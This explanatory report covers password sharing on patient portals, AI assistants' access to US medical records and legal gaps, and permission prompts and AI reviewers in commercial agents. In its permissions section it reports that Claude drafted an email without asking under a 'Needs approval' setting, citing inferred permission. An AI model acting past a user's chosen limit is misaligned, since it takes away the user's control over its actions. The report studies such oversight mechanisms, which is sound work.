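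Relatives of people with dementia commonly log in to patient portals as the patient. *Identification of Patient Portal Messages Sent from Non–Proxy Account Care Partners* (Portz, Martin and colleagues, 2024) studied 789 patients with dementia at Kaiser Permanente Colorado, a health system. Helpers had sent messages for 57% of them, and only 7% involved a proxy account.

In national US government surveys, the share of caregivers who had opened the online medical record of someone they cared for rose from 24% in 2020 to 51% in 2024, according to ASTP/ONC, the federal health technology office. The office calls this "proxy access", but its figures don't show whose login the caregivers used, so the increase may include a lot of password sharing.

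Parents also log in as their teenage children. American states let minors consent to some care, such as treatment for sexually transmitted infections, without a parent, and minors have privacy rights over the related records. Many hospitals therefore give teenagers their own accounts and offer parents separate proxy accounts that show less.

*Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians* (Ip, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined 3,429 accounts that belonged to patients aged 13 to 18 at three children's hospitals and had been used to send at least one message. A program searched the 25,642 messages for signs that a guardian had written them: third-person references to the patient, phrases such as "my son", or a guardian's signature. At each hospital, two physicians read the messages from 200 accounts without seeing the program's results, and the researchers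 used these readings to correct for the program's errors. They estimated that guardians had used 64%, 70% and 76% of the accounts at the three hospitals. Only 0.3% to 10% of the accounts had a registered proxy.

The method misses guardians who read without writing. It also excludes accounts with no sent messages, so the rate among all teenagers' accounts could be higher or lower. At two of the hospitals, accounts that guardians used were less likely to contain a teenager's message about a sensitive subject such as birth control. Ip and colleagues wonder whether teenagers hold back when they know a parent has access. But an account will also contain fewer messages from the teenager on any subject if a parent does most of the writing.

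### What a shared password costs

A clinician who gets a message from a patient's account can't be sure who wrote it. Hospitals also collect questionnaires and legal documents through portals. As Dukhanin, Wolff and colleagues (2025) note in *Users’ perspectives on a demonstration to increase shared access*, a hospital can't tell whether the patient or a relative filled in a questionnaire or uploaded an advance directive, which records a patient's wishes for future care. A daughter who reports that her mother's pain is mild may be guessing, and the doctor will read her guess as the patient's own report.

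Software can identify some of these messages after they are sent. Liang, Vedak and colleagues (2024), in *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access*, gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, 2,088 messages from teenagers' accounts. It caught 98% of the messages guardians had written, but wrongly attributed about one in nine of the teenagers' own messages to a guardian. This kind of check would work less well on AI agents, because an agent can write "I need to move my appointment" exactly as the patient would, while a mother writing about her son tends to reveal that she is not the patient.

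The password also opens the whole record, including old diagnoses, drug use and reproductive decisions that the patient may not want her family to know. At most hospitals in Latulipe's study, a proxy account would have exposed much of the same information. But many people reuse passwords, so a shared one can also open other accounts. The University of Manitoba warns that a caregiver could get into the patient's online banking.

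The mother can end her daughter's access only by changing the password, which also locks out anyone else who helps her. Some patients can't even do that. One relative told Dukhanin and colleagues that it was easier to create an account for a patient with dementia, who had no computer or smartphone, and log in as the patient. That patient may never have known the password.

A proxy account doesn't stop a relative from taking over. One physician told the researchers about a patient who "shrunk away" as her sister, who had proxy access, became more involved. But the clinic knew which messages came from the sister and could tell her it would discuss them at the next visit.

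### Why people choose the password

At the 26 hospitals without proxy accounts for adults, relatives had no formal way to use the portal. Elsewhere, registering for one of these accounts can be slow. *Shared Access to Adults' Patient Portals* describes a 2023 exercise in which 18 volunteers made 24 attempts to give or get proxy access at 17 health care organisations. Fifteen attempts succeeded. Eight of these took less than an hour, but six took more than a day. In five of the 24 attempts, volunteers had to mail a paper form or deliver it in person.

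One volunteer's husband was not a patient at the organisation, so he needed a new account, which required the organisation to link his identity to Experian credit data. Technical support told another volunteer that an adult patient could not give anyone else access, and that the volunteer should use the patient's login. The volunteers belonged to a group that works on shared access, so ordinary families would probably have more trouble.

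The name "proxy access" is also a problem. *Co-Designing an Initiative to Increase Shared Access to Older Adults' Patient Portals* reports that many people found it too easy to confuse with "health care proxy", someone who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't.

A patient can share a password in seconds, and a relative can use it the same evening a worrying test result arrives. Latulipe told Reuters Health that patients anxious to see a result most likely aren't thinking about privacy when they ask for help.

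Hospitals can remove some of these obstacles. In Alberta, Canada, the health service first registered proxies on paper, which was slow, and later moved the process online. *Tracing the Decisions That Shaped the Development of MyChart* explains that the service also created empty "shell" accounts for relatives who had no portal account of their own.

### A campaign to raise registration

If people share passwords mainly because registering a relative takes effort or they don't know they can, making registration easier and telling them about it should reduce the sharing. Three American health systems tried this for a year at five clinics, starting in 2022. Staff handed out brochures, raised the subject in phone calls and visits, and helped patients register a relative on request. Gleason, DesRoches and colleagues (2025), in *A Multisite Demonstration of Shared Access to Older Adults’ Patient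 Portals*, followed 16,005 patients aged 65 and over. The last column of the table below is calculated from their counts.

| Period | Patients who newly registered a proxy | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months before | 110 of 14,758 (0.7%) | 18 |
| 12 months during | 195 of 14,594 (1.3%) | 16 |
| 6 months after | 91 of 14,016 (0.6%) | 15 |

The percentage was higher during the campaign only because that period was twice as long. Gleason and colleagues conclude that the campaign had "modest success" in increasing registration, but their figures show no increase. Relatives with proxy accounts did log in somewhat more often afterwards, averaging 6.8 times a month compared with 5.9 before. The study had no comparison group, so the campaign may not have caused this increase.

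One reason for the failure is that the message reached few people. In a survey at the end, only 43% of patients said they knew about shared access. About 7% of all respondents remembered receiving written material, and 8% remembered talking to staff about it. Only 15% of those invited answered the survey, and the others may have remembered less.

Registration was fairly easy at these clinics, according to comments that Dukhanin and colleagues collected, but many relatives still saw no reason to switch. A proxy account offered much the same functions as the patient's login, so relatives who already had the password gained little by registering. One preferred the husband's login because there was "no additional account to keep track of". Another was used to logging in as the patient on other websites under a financial power of attorney. Even clinicians often admitted that they didn't use shared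 access when caring for their own relatives. Of the 91 relatives and other helpers who answered the survey, 53% used the patient's login, 34% used their own, and the rest varied.

So the effort of signing up explains only part of the problem. A second login is still a nuisance after sign-up, and even a one-minute form is more work than using the patient's password, which already gives full access. Scerpella, Salmi and colleagues (2025), in *Solutions for Increased Adoption of Patient Portal Shared Access*, consulted 47 patients, relatives, hospital leaders and others about the campaign's materials and other ways to promote shared access. They concluded that hospitals needed a process "easier than password sharing", while relatives wanted a more convincing reason not to use the patient's login. The researchers helped one health system make an instructional video but did not measure whether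 it raised registration.

Hospitals could also discourage password sharing. The campaign site with the highest proxy registration warned people who wrote from someone else's account that it might deactivate the account if they continued. About 25% of its patients had a registered proxy, compared with 5% at the primary care site. The warnings may not explain the difference, because the site was a geriatric clinic, whose patients tend to need more help, and a cancer clinic for older patients reached 20%. Even with the warnings, 23 of the 49 relatives and other helpers surveyed at the site used the patient's login. Stricter enforcement could also cut off patients who depend on help. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, caregivers more often manage portals for patients who are older, don't speak English or have public insurance.

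Asking people to register a proxy soon after they open a portal account may work better than asking later. Among people who had opened an account in the six months before the campaign, 2.6% registered a proxy, compared with 1.2% of established users, although the first figure represents only 16 people. New users may not yet be used to sharing a password.

Dukhanin and colleagues suggest going further and making shared access opt-out, for example for a patient's emergency contacts. This would remove the effort of signing up, but a patient who names a neighbour to call after a fall hasn't agreed to let the neighbour read her psychiatric notes. Latulipe's team recommended that proxy accounts start with very limited access. That restriction would make an opt-out default much safer, though patients would still need to know that the access existed.

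### Where an AI agent differs from a relative

Relatives have limited time, and in the Colorado study those without proxy accounts sent an average of six messages over the study period. An AI agent could read years of notes in minutes and write to every clinic the patient uses. A fault in a popular agent could also affect thousands of patients before anyone notices, whereas a daughter who misunderstands a prescription affects one parent.

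Most relatives care about the patient and have to live with the consequences if they betray her trust. Some abuse their access, but an agent has no family tie, and the company that runs it has its own commercial interests. Changing the password would not delete copies of the record that the company had kept.

Clinicians may also be using AI. Gleason and DeGennaro (2025) note in *Evaluating ChatGPT in Portal Messaging for Dementia Care* that ChatGPT can draft clinicians' replies in the portal made by Epic, a large supplier of health record software. If Maria's agent writes under her name and ChatGPT drafts the reply, the clinician may be the only person who reads the exchange, and would have no reason to suspect that Maria hadn't written her messages.

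The extra effort that puts families off should be less of an obstacle for software, because an agent can keep track of any number of logins and its developer could build a proper registration process once for all its users. But a portal that checks a helper's identity against credit data is designed for human helpers. If the portal can't register software or accept credentials that name both the user and the agent, the agent can get in only with the patient's password.

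Services can also enforce their rules more easily against a company than against millions of families. A hospital is unlikely to sue a daughter for reading her mother's test results, but Amazon has sued Perplexity over an agent that shops through customers' logins.

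## AI assistants connected to American medical records

By late 2026, American users could let ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot read their medical records through a connection that they set up and could later end, without sharing their patient portal password. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), so these connections could soon become a common way for records to leave a clinic.

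### Linking a clinic's records

Suppose Maria wants ChatGPT to explain a blood test using her medical records. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late November 2026, she opens the Health tab, finds her clinic in a list, signs in to its portal and completes the clinic's consent steps. ChatGPT then copies her records and asks her to check a list of conditions and medicines. The portal login is the only identity check the page describes. A daughter who knows her mother's password could therefore link her mother's records to her own ChatGPT account, although OpenAI intends the connection for users' own records.

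Anthropic's Claude relies on HealthEx, a company that gathers a patient's records from different providers. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that users prove who they are with a government ID and a biometric check. According to a setup guide by the training company GUVI, the user then authorizes HealthEx and Claude to access health data for up to a year and logs in to each provider's portal. The guide estimates 15 minutes for the whole process, but *Claude Healthcare quick impressions*, a January 2026 account by the user evestel, describes a "15-Click" nightmare of forgotten passwords and old record systems.

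Copilot Health, a preview for American adults with personal Microsoft 365 subscriptions, also gets records through HealthEx. The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* describes two routes, one through direct connections to providers' systems and the other through a national network's service for people who want their own records.

The assistants differ in how much of the record they take. OpenAI copies the connected records, including test results, prescriptions and vital signs, to its own systems. HIT Consultant reports that Claude retrieves only the part it needs from HealthEx, such as a medication list. Less of the record should reach the AI company this way, though HealthEx must still handle all of it.

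Users can withhold some types of data. HealthEx lets them choose which types of record Claude can see, from immunizations to clinical notes. Google lets users of its health app switch off individual categories of medical records. OpenAI's help page says users can choose categories of data from Apple Health and Health Connect, which store health data on phones. For hospital records, it mentions only a choice of which accounts to connect, so any finer choice would depend on the hospital's own consent screen.

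If Maria disconnects the clinic, OpenAI deletes the synced records within 30 days. Anything ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation stays until she deletes that conversation. If its memory feature is on, ChatGPT can also save details from those conversations for later use, and OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) lists memories among the things users can delete themselves. Disconnecting the clinic could therefore leave a diagnosis in both her conversations and ChatGPT's memories.

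ChatGPT cannot change a provider's records. It could read Maria's drug list, but it would need another kind of access to request her repeat prescription. HealthEx announced at the Claude launch that its service would eventually let people book appointments and refill prescriptions, which would extend the permission from reading records to taking actions.

A read-only connection can still lead to disclosure if the assistant can also send messages. OpenAI gives the example of sending a running partner a training plan based on the user's health data. It says it has added safeguards to check that such sharing matches the user's request, and that ChatGPT may ask for confirmation before some sensitive actions.

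### Terms that changed within months

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced the product in January as a separate space for health conversations, but more than 70% of health conversations among people with access still took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. In July OpenAI therefore let users allow ChatGPT to use their records in any conversation, for instance to consider an allergy when recommending a restaurant. This is convenient, but it also means that a patient who connected her records to understand one blood test has made them available for many other purposes.

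The terms changed again by November:

| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default before ChatGPT uses connected records | Ask the user | "Allow low-risk actions" |
| Training on the synced records themselves | No | No |
| Training on conversations that draw on them | No, whatever the user's general setting | Possible, depending on the user's general setting |

ChatGPT's permission settings, from strictest to most permissive, are "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions". The default, "Allow low-risk actions", is more permissive than "Allow read actions", so it presumably lets ChatGPT read connected records without asking each time. Users who want to approve each use now have to change the setting.

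The training change matters because a conversation can contain the same information as the record. If Maria asks what her HIV result means, OpenAI will not train its models on the synced result but may train them on the conversation unless she has turned off "Improve the model for everyone".

Both changes have a rationale. A prompt before every health question would add to granularity fatigue, and OpenAI says the conversations help it build a more capable health assistant. Connecting records is still opt-in. *Connecting Your Health Records Into ChatGPT*, a guide from OpenAI's records partner b.well, says that "nothing is shared by default". But once a user has connected her records, her silence now permits a use that OpenAI had ruled out four months earlier. In its notice, OpenAI says only that it may tell users about material changes by email or notification, and it does not specify whether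 the new terms cover conversations held under the old ones.

Anthropic told Fortune in January 2026 that it never trains models on users' connected health data (*Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*). A promise like this protects users only while the company keeps it, so users also depend on what the law requires when a company changes its terms.

### Where HIPAA stops

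By default, HIPAA lets a clinic share Maria's records for ordinary care without asking her. The first version of the privacy rule, from 2000, would have required most providers to get patients' consent before using or sharing records for treatment, payment and health care operations. HHS dropped that requirement in 2002, before providers had to comply, partly because a pharmacist could not have started on a new customer's phoned-in prescription until the customer came in and signed a form.

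The clinic needs a signed authorization for many other purposes, including most marketing, the sale of records, and disclosure to a life insurer or to a law firm looking for clients. The form must warn the patient that the recipient may pass the information on and that HIPAA may then no longer protect it. She can revoke her authorization in writing, but this does not undo what others have already done in reliance on it.

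When Maria connects an assistant, she is normally using a different power, her right to get a copy of her own records. HIPAA binds health care providers, insurers, the firms that process their claims, and companies that handle records on their behalf. An app that a patient chooses for herself is usually none of these, so HIPAA stops applying to the copy once the app receives it. According to OpenAI's help page, Health in ChatGPT does not come with a business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires when a company handles records for a provider. OpenAI also sells versions for hospitals and clinicians that support HIPAA compliance. HIPAA could therefore protect a blood test result in the version of ChatGPT that Maria's doctor uses, but not the same result in Maria's own account.

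The clinic can do little to protect the patient from a bad choice of app. It may warn her, but federal rules against "information blocking" generally stop it from refusing a connection because it distrusts the app's privacy terms.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, covers part of the gap. It can act against companies that deceive their users or treat them unfairly. Its Health Breach Notification Rule also requires many health apps to tell users when someone obtains their data without permission, and it counts a company's own unauthorized disclosure as a breach. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a drug discount service it accused of passing users' health information to advertising companies. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. Much of this protection depends on what the company has promised, so it is weaker when the company's terms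 are vague.

Some states go further, including Washington and Nevada, whose health data laws are named in OpenAI's notice. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent to collect or share health data beyond what a company needs to provide the service requested, and a signed authorization to sell it. It also requires a company that receives a deletion request to pass it on to others that hold the data, a step that the GDPR's rules on withdrawing consent leave unclear. Residents can sue under Washington's law but not Nevada's. In other states, patients may have only a general privacy law, or none.

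### A scope for laboratory results

A patient can reduce her dependence on these laws by sending the app less data. Most modern record systems can exchange data in a format called FHIR, which divides a record into standard types of item. For example, a prescription is a "MedicationRequest" and a blood test result is an "Observation". SMART on FHIR is a set of rules for connecting apps to this data. The app sends the patient to the provider's login page with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes. If she agrees, the provider issues an access token limited to those scopes, and the app never sees her password.

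A scope for laboratory results, shortened slightly, looks like this:

`patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`

The first word limits the app to one patient's record. "Observation" is the type of item, and the letters "rs" let the app read and search. The letters for creating, updating and deleting are missing, so the app cannot change anything. The ending narrows the scope to laboratory results. Without it, the app could also read Maria's blood pressure, her answers to questionnaires and whether she smokes.

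A 2020 federal rule required certified record software to let patients decide which types of information an app could receive. A 2024 rule set a January 2026 deadline for adding finer categories, such as laboratory results. It also required the software to cut off an app's access within an hour of a patient's request.

These rules apply to the record software, so an app can still request everything. They also set a minimum for how long access can last but no maximum. An app that can store its credentials securely must be able to keep its access for at least three months without a new login. This is convenient for patients who don't want to reconnect often, but Germany's default, under which a practice's access expires automatically, is more protective.

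A narrow scope can still expose sensitive information. A cholesterol test and an HIV test are both laboratory results, so Maria could not use this scope to share one without the other. The sensitive categories in the Indianapolis trial were closer to how patients think about privacy. "Read only" limits what the app can do to the clinic's record, but not what the company does with its copy.

Good public evidence on how often patients narrow an app's request is hard to find. The products encourage broad requests because their main selling point is a complete picture. Copilot Health offers to combine medication lists, visit summaries and test results from more than 50,000 hospitals and other providers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft unveils Copilot Health as an AI health companion for consumers*. A patient who wants this has a reason to tick every box. Few patients in Indianapolis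 used the finer data settings even with a helper beside them, so few people are likely to use such settings alone on a phone after 15 minutes of logins.

People may also approve more than they realise. Flexpa's *Identity verification* shows the consent screen of a company that connects health plans to apps. In a notice that users must expand to read, the company tells subscribers to employer plans that they will share the information of every member of the plan. A father who agrees without opening the notice could send an app his teenage daughter's records as well as his own.

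### The "treatment" label

Records can also leave a clinic without the patient connecting anything. Two national networks, Carequality and TEFCA, let health care organisations request records from one another. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026) explains that private organisations created Carequality, while Congress created TEFCA and the federal government runs it. If Maria arrives unconscious at an emergency department in another state, the doctors can use a network to find out what drugs she takes.

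Each request for records carries a label stating its purpose. When the label is "treatment", the software that receives the request normally sends the records automatically. HIPAA allows this without the patient's consent, and its rule that organisations disclose only the minimum necessary does not apply to requests from treating providers. A "treatment" label can therefore give access to far more of the record than a scope limited to laboratory results.

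The networks do not check whether each requester is treating the patient. King & Spalding's *Navigating recent developments in the health information technology sector*, a law firm's explainer, says that this job falls to the companies that connect organisations to the networks. These companies must make sure that their customers' requests follow the rules, but they also earn money from those customers.

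A HealthEx user has to prove her identity to get her own records, and a German practice normally needs a patient's insurance card to access that patient's records. But a business on the American networks that has passed its initial vetting can request a stranger's records by claiming to be treating her.

### Epic's case against Health Gorilla

In January 2026 the record software supplier Epic and four health care organisations sued Health Gorilla, which connects organisations to both networks, and more than a dozen other companies and people. The plaintiffs allege that Health Gorilla's customers falsely claimed to be treating patients and took nearly 300,000 records from organisations that use Epic's software. Fierce Healthcare's *GuardDog Telehealth, Epic reach agreement in ongoing fraud lawsuit over health records* quotes Epic as saying that the firms also took an unknown number of records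 from other organisations, including the health service for US veterans.

According to the complaint, some of the firms marketed the records to lawyers looking for people to join mass lawsuits. The defendants also allegedly used fictitious websites, shell companies and fake provider numbers, and inserted "junk data" into records to appear to be treating patients (Wicklund, 2026). If that is true, a doctor could later rely on an entry that someone invented to disguise a request. The plaintiffs also allege that Health Gorilla knew what its customers were doing or ignored clear signs of it.

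Health Gorilla has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs skipped the dispute procedures that the networks' contracts require, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*. According to the newsletter Health API Guy, it also argues that Epic and the hospitals have no contract rights they can enforce against it, that they have not identified any false statement it made, and that at most they allege it should have known about a fraud, not that it knew. These arguments address whether the claims are legally sufficient and do not settle what Health Gorilla's customers did with the records.

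One customer, GuardDog Telehealth, accepted a judgment in March, and *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, by Health API Guy, summarises its admissions. GuardDog's whole business was to request medical records, summarise them and supply them to law firms, and it obtained the records by claiming they were for treatment. It also admitted that Health Gorilla knew about its business, and that Unit 387, another defendant, had told it the practice was allowed. GuardDog thus obtained records that a law firm would normally need the patient's signature to get.

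GuardDog's admissions are strong evidence about GuardDog but weaker evidence about Health Gorilla, because GuardDog was settling a case against itself and its statements do not bind the other defendants.

Epic accused SelfRx, a firm that helps people manage chronic conditions, of retrieving more than 100,000 records. Olsen (2026), in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*, reports that Epic dropped the claims in June and that SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records. Epic's *Abuse on the interoperability networks* quotes a sworn declaration by SelfRx's founder that the firm requested records for only 21 patients. Epic maintains that someone took the rest using SelfRx's entry in the Carequality directory. If both accounts are right, someone impersonated the company to get those records.

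Patients have sued too. They accuse Health Gorilla of negligence, among other things, and some of them also name Epic or the hospitals, arguing that these should have protected the records better. The disputes stood as follows at the latest rulings and filings:

| Dispute | State | What it has established |
|---|---|---|
| Epic and others v. Health Gorilla | Pending; in August 2026 a judicial panel said it intended to add the case to the patients' lawsuits in Florida | No finding that Health Gorilla broke the law |
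| Epic's claims against GuardDog | Agreed judgment, March 2026; GuardDog must delete the records and may never use either network again | GuardDog's own admissions, with no trial and no damages |
| Epic's claims against SelfRx | Dropped, June 2026 | Nothing about who took the records |
| Nine proposed class actions by patients | Sent to one federal judge in Florida, August 2026 | No findings yet |

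The panel decides only where related cases should be heard. Its order refers to Health Gorilla's conduct as having "led to all the alleged breaches", but it also lists what Health Gorilla knew, and whether its customers misused the networks at all, among the unanswered questions.

Epic has a commercial interest in disputes over access to the networks, because it also connects organisations to them and so competes with Health Gorilla. It could be right that some requests are false and still gain from cutting off a rival. In 2024 Epic clashed with Particle Health, another data company, over whether some of Particle's customers were really requesting records for treatment. Particle then sued Epic for abusing its market power. In September 2025 a judge let the main monopoly claims proceed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*. Epic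 pointed out that the judge had also called the corrective plan that Carequality imposed on Particle "entirely reasonable", as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit* reports.

That is a good argument for letting someone without a competing business enforce the rules. According to Olsen (2026), in *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts*, the federal health technology office awarded a new contract to oversee TEFCA's rules in June 2026, when the network had carried about a billion records.

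Patients like Maria could also catch some false requests because they know which clinics have treated them, but they are unlikely to hear of these requests. HIPAA gives patients the right to a list of certain disclosures of their records, which excludes disclosures for treatment. A firm that falsely labels its request as treatment therefore keeps it off the list.

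## Permission prompts in commercial AI agents

An AI agent may stop and ask the user for permission before it sends an email or deletes a file. Someone who works with agents can face dozens of these permission prompts a day, whereas patients in Indianapolis filled in one consent form in a single sitting. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let a second AI model answer many of the prompts.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 permission systems that researchers and developers had proposed since 2024, then tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026.

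### From a wish to an enforced limit

Michael and Roesner divide a permission system into three parts:

| Part | Question | Main approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | How does the user state a policy? | Plain language; fixed options such as "always", "once" and "never"; labels that mark data as private or public; structured rules; program code; no way to state one |
| Derivation | How does the system get a policy it can apply? | Use the user's choice exactly; translate it by fixed steps; have an AI model translate it; have an AI model predict it from the task or past choices |
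| Enforcement | How does the system check each action? | Ordinary program code; an AI model's judgment; a prompt to the user; trust in the agent to comply |

Suppose Maria tells her agent to pay the clinic no more than her $40 bill. In one design, an AI model turns her sentence into a rule that names the clinic and sets a $40 maximum, and ordinary code checks each payment against the rule. The code gives the same answer every time, whatever the agent has read since. But if the model leaves the clinic's name out of the rule, the agent can pay up to $40 to anyone. In another design, an AI model checks each payment against Maria's original sentence. It could allow for a $2 card charge that Maria forgot to mention, but it could also give a different answer about the same payment tomorrow.

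Twelve of the 21 proposals were designed to spare users the work of writing policies. Eleven expressed policies in a formal language with a precise meaning, and twelve enforced them without relying on an AI model's judgment. None of the 21 fully achieved all three goals. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions.

Nearly all the proposals that considered attackers assumed that the company running the agent was trustworthy, and only one tried to protect users' data from that company. The others would not help a user if the company changed its terms, as OpenAI did when it allowed training on more health conversations.

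### Five products in mid-2026

Michael and Roesner tested Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, as well as OpenAI's ChatGPT in ordinary chat, ChatGPT's agent mode (which operates a browser on OpenAI's computers), and the programming agent Codex. They gave each agent access to a test account or folder if it allowed this, set it tasks under each available setting, then withdrew the access and tried again.

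| Product | When it asked | What the user could control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Depended on the setting for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | The setting, but not the AI reviewer that sometimes acted under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Before using a folder or deleting files in it | Whether to give access, but not how to take it back from that session |
| ChatGPT, chat | Before every action that a permission covered | Each action, with no way to approve in advance |
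| ChatGPT, agent mode | Never, for actions in its remote browser | Nothing |
| Codex | Before actions that needed approval | Each action, or an AI reviewer for every tool in the session |

The products tended either to ask for permission constantly or to hand the decision to an AI model that users could barely see or control. Codex was the most open about this, because users had to turn on its AI reviewer themselves and could turn it off at any time. But they couldn't, for example, let the reviewer handle file edits and keep decisions about email for themselves.

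Claude was less open. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's technical log recorded that the action needed no approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but the user had picked the setting that was supposed to trigger a prompt, and could prevent such decisions only by blocking the tool entirely.

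New Claude Cowork sessions started without the old permissions, but a reopened session could still delete files, although Cowork's warning suggested otherwise. The researchers found no way to revoke that permission except through the computer's operating system or by uninstalling the app.

### What changed by the end of the year

Both companies have since moved towards fewer prompts. ChatGPT's chat mode no longer has to ask every time. Users can choose a separate permission level for each connected account, from the same levels that govern connected medical records. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that changing the level does not disconnect the app, so a user who switches to "Always ask" will get more prompts, but ChatGPT will keep its access to the account until she disconnects it.

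Anthropic made "auto mode" the default, in which a second AI model reviews actions, blocks those it classifies as dangerous and allows the rest. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change in August for individual and team users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An October update extended it to new sessions in most Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, except in the configuration for customers covered by HIPAA, which still started with manual approval.

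Users can switch back, and Anthropic's browser extension lists the sites a user has approved and lets her revoke each one. But for people who never open the settings, an AI reviewer has replaced the prompts. Anthropic gains from this because an agent that doesn't wait for answers can do more work. The company says teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Whether users also gain depends on how well they were answering the prompts.

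### Do people read the prompts?

Phone makers faced an earlier version of this problem. Some phones used to ask for every permission when a person installed an app. Most now ask when an app first needs something, such as the phone's location. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point out that this works for phones because an app needs only a handful of permissions. An agent may need many pieces of data for a single task, and nobody can list them all in advance. Earlier research found that even phone users often granted too much or too little access, because they misunderstood the request, the design misled them, or they were tired of deciding.

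Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. People would approve nearly everything if they read carefully and nearly every request was harmless, so these figures don't prove that people click without reading, though they are often taken to. OpenAI published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company, of which 720 needed approval. An AI reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 713 of the 720 (99%), so a perfectly attentive person might approve as many requests as a careless one.

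Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which it takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That may be right, but users can also reject a plan because they prefer another method, so the two rejection rates don't measure the same thing.

A better test is to plant a harmful request and count how many people notice it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

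The decline fits granularity fatigue, but fatigue doesn't fully explain the misses, since five in six testers missed the command even early on. Some may not have understood it. Mistakes in the test environment also had no consequences for the testers, and developers may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic used these results to justify a change that benefits it, but 13.6% is so low that manual approval would look unsafe even if the true rate were much higher.

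People respond better to permission prompts that describe a consequence they recognise. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain words. The 34 people who were asked to approve every action refused 59.6% of the unrequested ones. That is far higher than 13.6%, although the two figures come from different tasks and 18 prompts are too few to tire many people.

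Some of the approvals in Yan's study were probably deliberate. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport and confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. A high approval rate for actions outside the original request is therefore not always a sign of inattention.

Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of active users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

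### How prompts multiply

The burden grows with the number of agents. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent asks for permission 30 times a working day, one request in 500 is harmful, and each harmful request that gets through costs $200, the same as the cancellation fee that Jason Yeh's assistant ran up. Assume also that the user refuses 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 prompts of the day and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did.

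| | 1 agent | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per day | 30 | 120 | 300 |
| Daily time to read each for ten seconds | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Harmful requests in 20 working days | 1.2 | 4.8 | 12 |
| Harmful requests missed | 1.0 | 4.3 | 11.2 |
| Cost of the misses | $200 | $860 | $2,230 |

Most of the increase comes from the number of requests, and a little comes from declining attention. The example also understates the difficulty for the user, because it ignores the effort of remembering what each of ten agents was doing.

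With one agent, a user who approves everything unread loses an average of about $240 a month, which she might accept to avoid the interruptions. But the average doesn't show the more serious risk, which is that a single missed request could move $20,000 to a stranger and cost her as much as 100 of the $200 cancellation fees. It makes sense for her to focus on the few requests that could do that much damage, if something can identify them.

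### Approving a whole task

An agent can ask for approval once, before it starts. In one version of its browser side panel, Claude lists the websites it will use and the steps it will follow, and the user approves the plan or asks for changes. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude then works within the plan but still asks before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. For Maria's errand, one plan could replace a dozen prompts, and she could judge the steps together and might notice, for example, that the plan cancels her old appointment before it finds a new one.

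However, an agent often can't know its full plan at the start. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain that different routes to the same goal may use different data and services, so permission for one route doesn't necessarily cover another. If the clinic's site is down, Maria's agent might try a booking company that would also receive her date of birth and insurance number. The agent would have to ask her again or treat her earlier approval as covering something she never saw.

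An approval can also become outdated. Zhou and Zhang describe a message whose recipient changes after an agent has prepared and queued it but before it is sent. Checking permission only at the start would miss this change. A plan that lists a website also does little to specify what the agent may do there, which is a serious gap on a portal where Maria can both book appointments and message her doctor.

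The newer Cowork version of the side panel no longer uses the plan. Claude either asks before each action or, by default, relies on the AI reviewer.

### Asking only about risky actions

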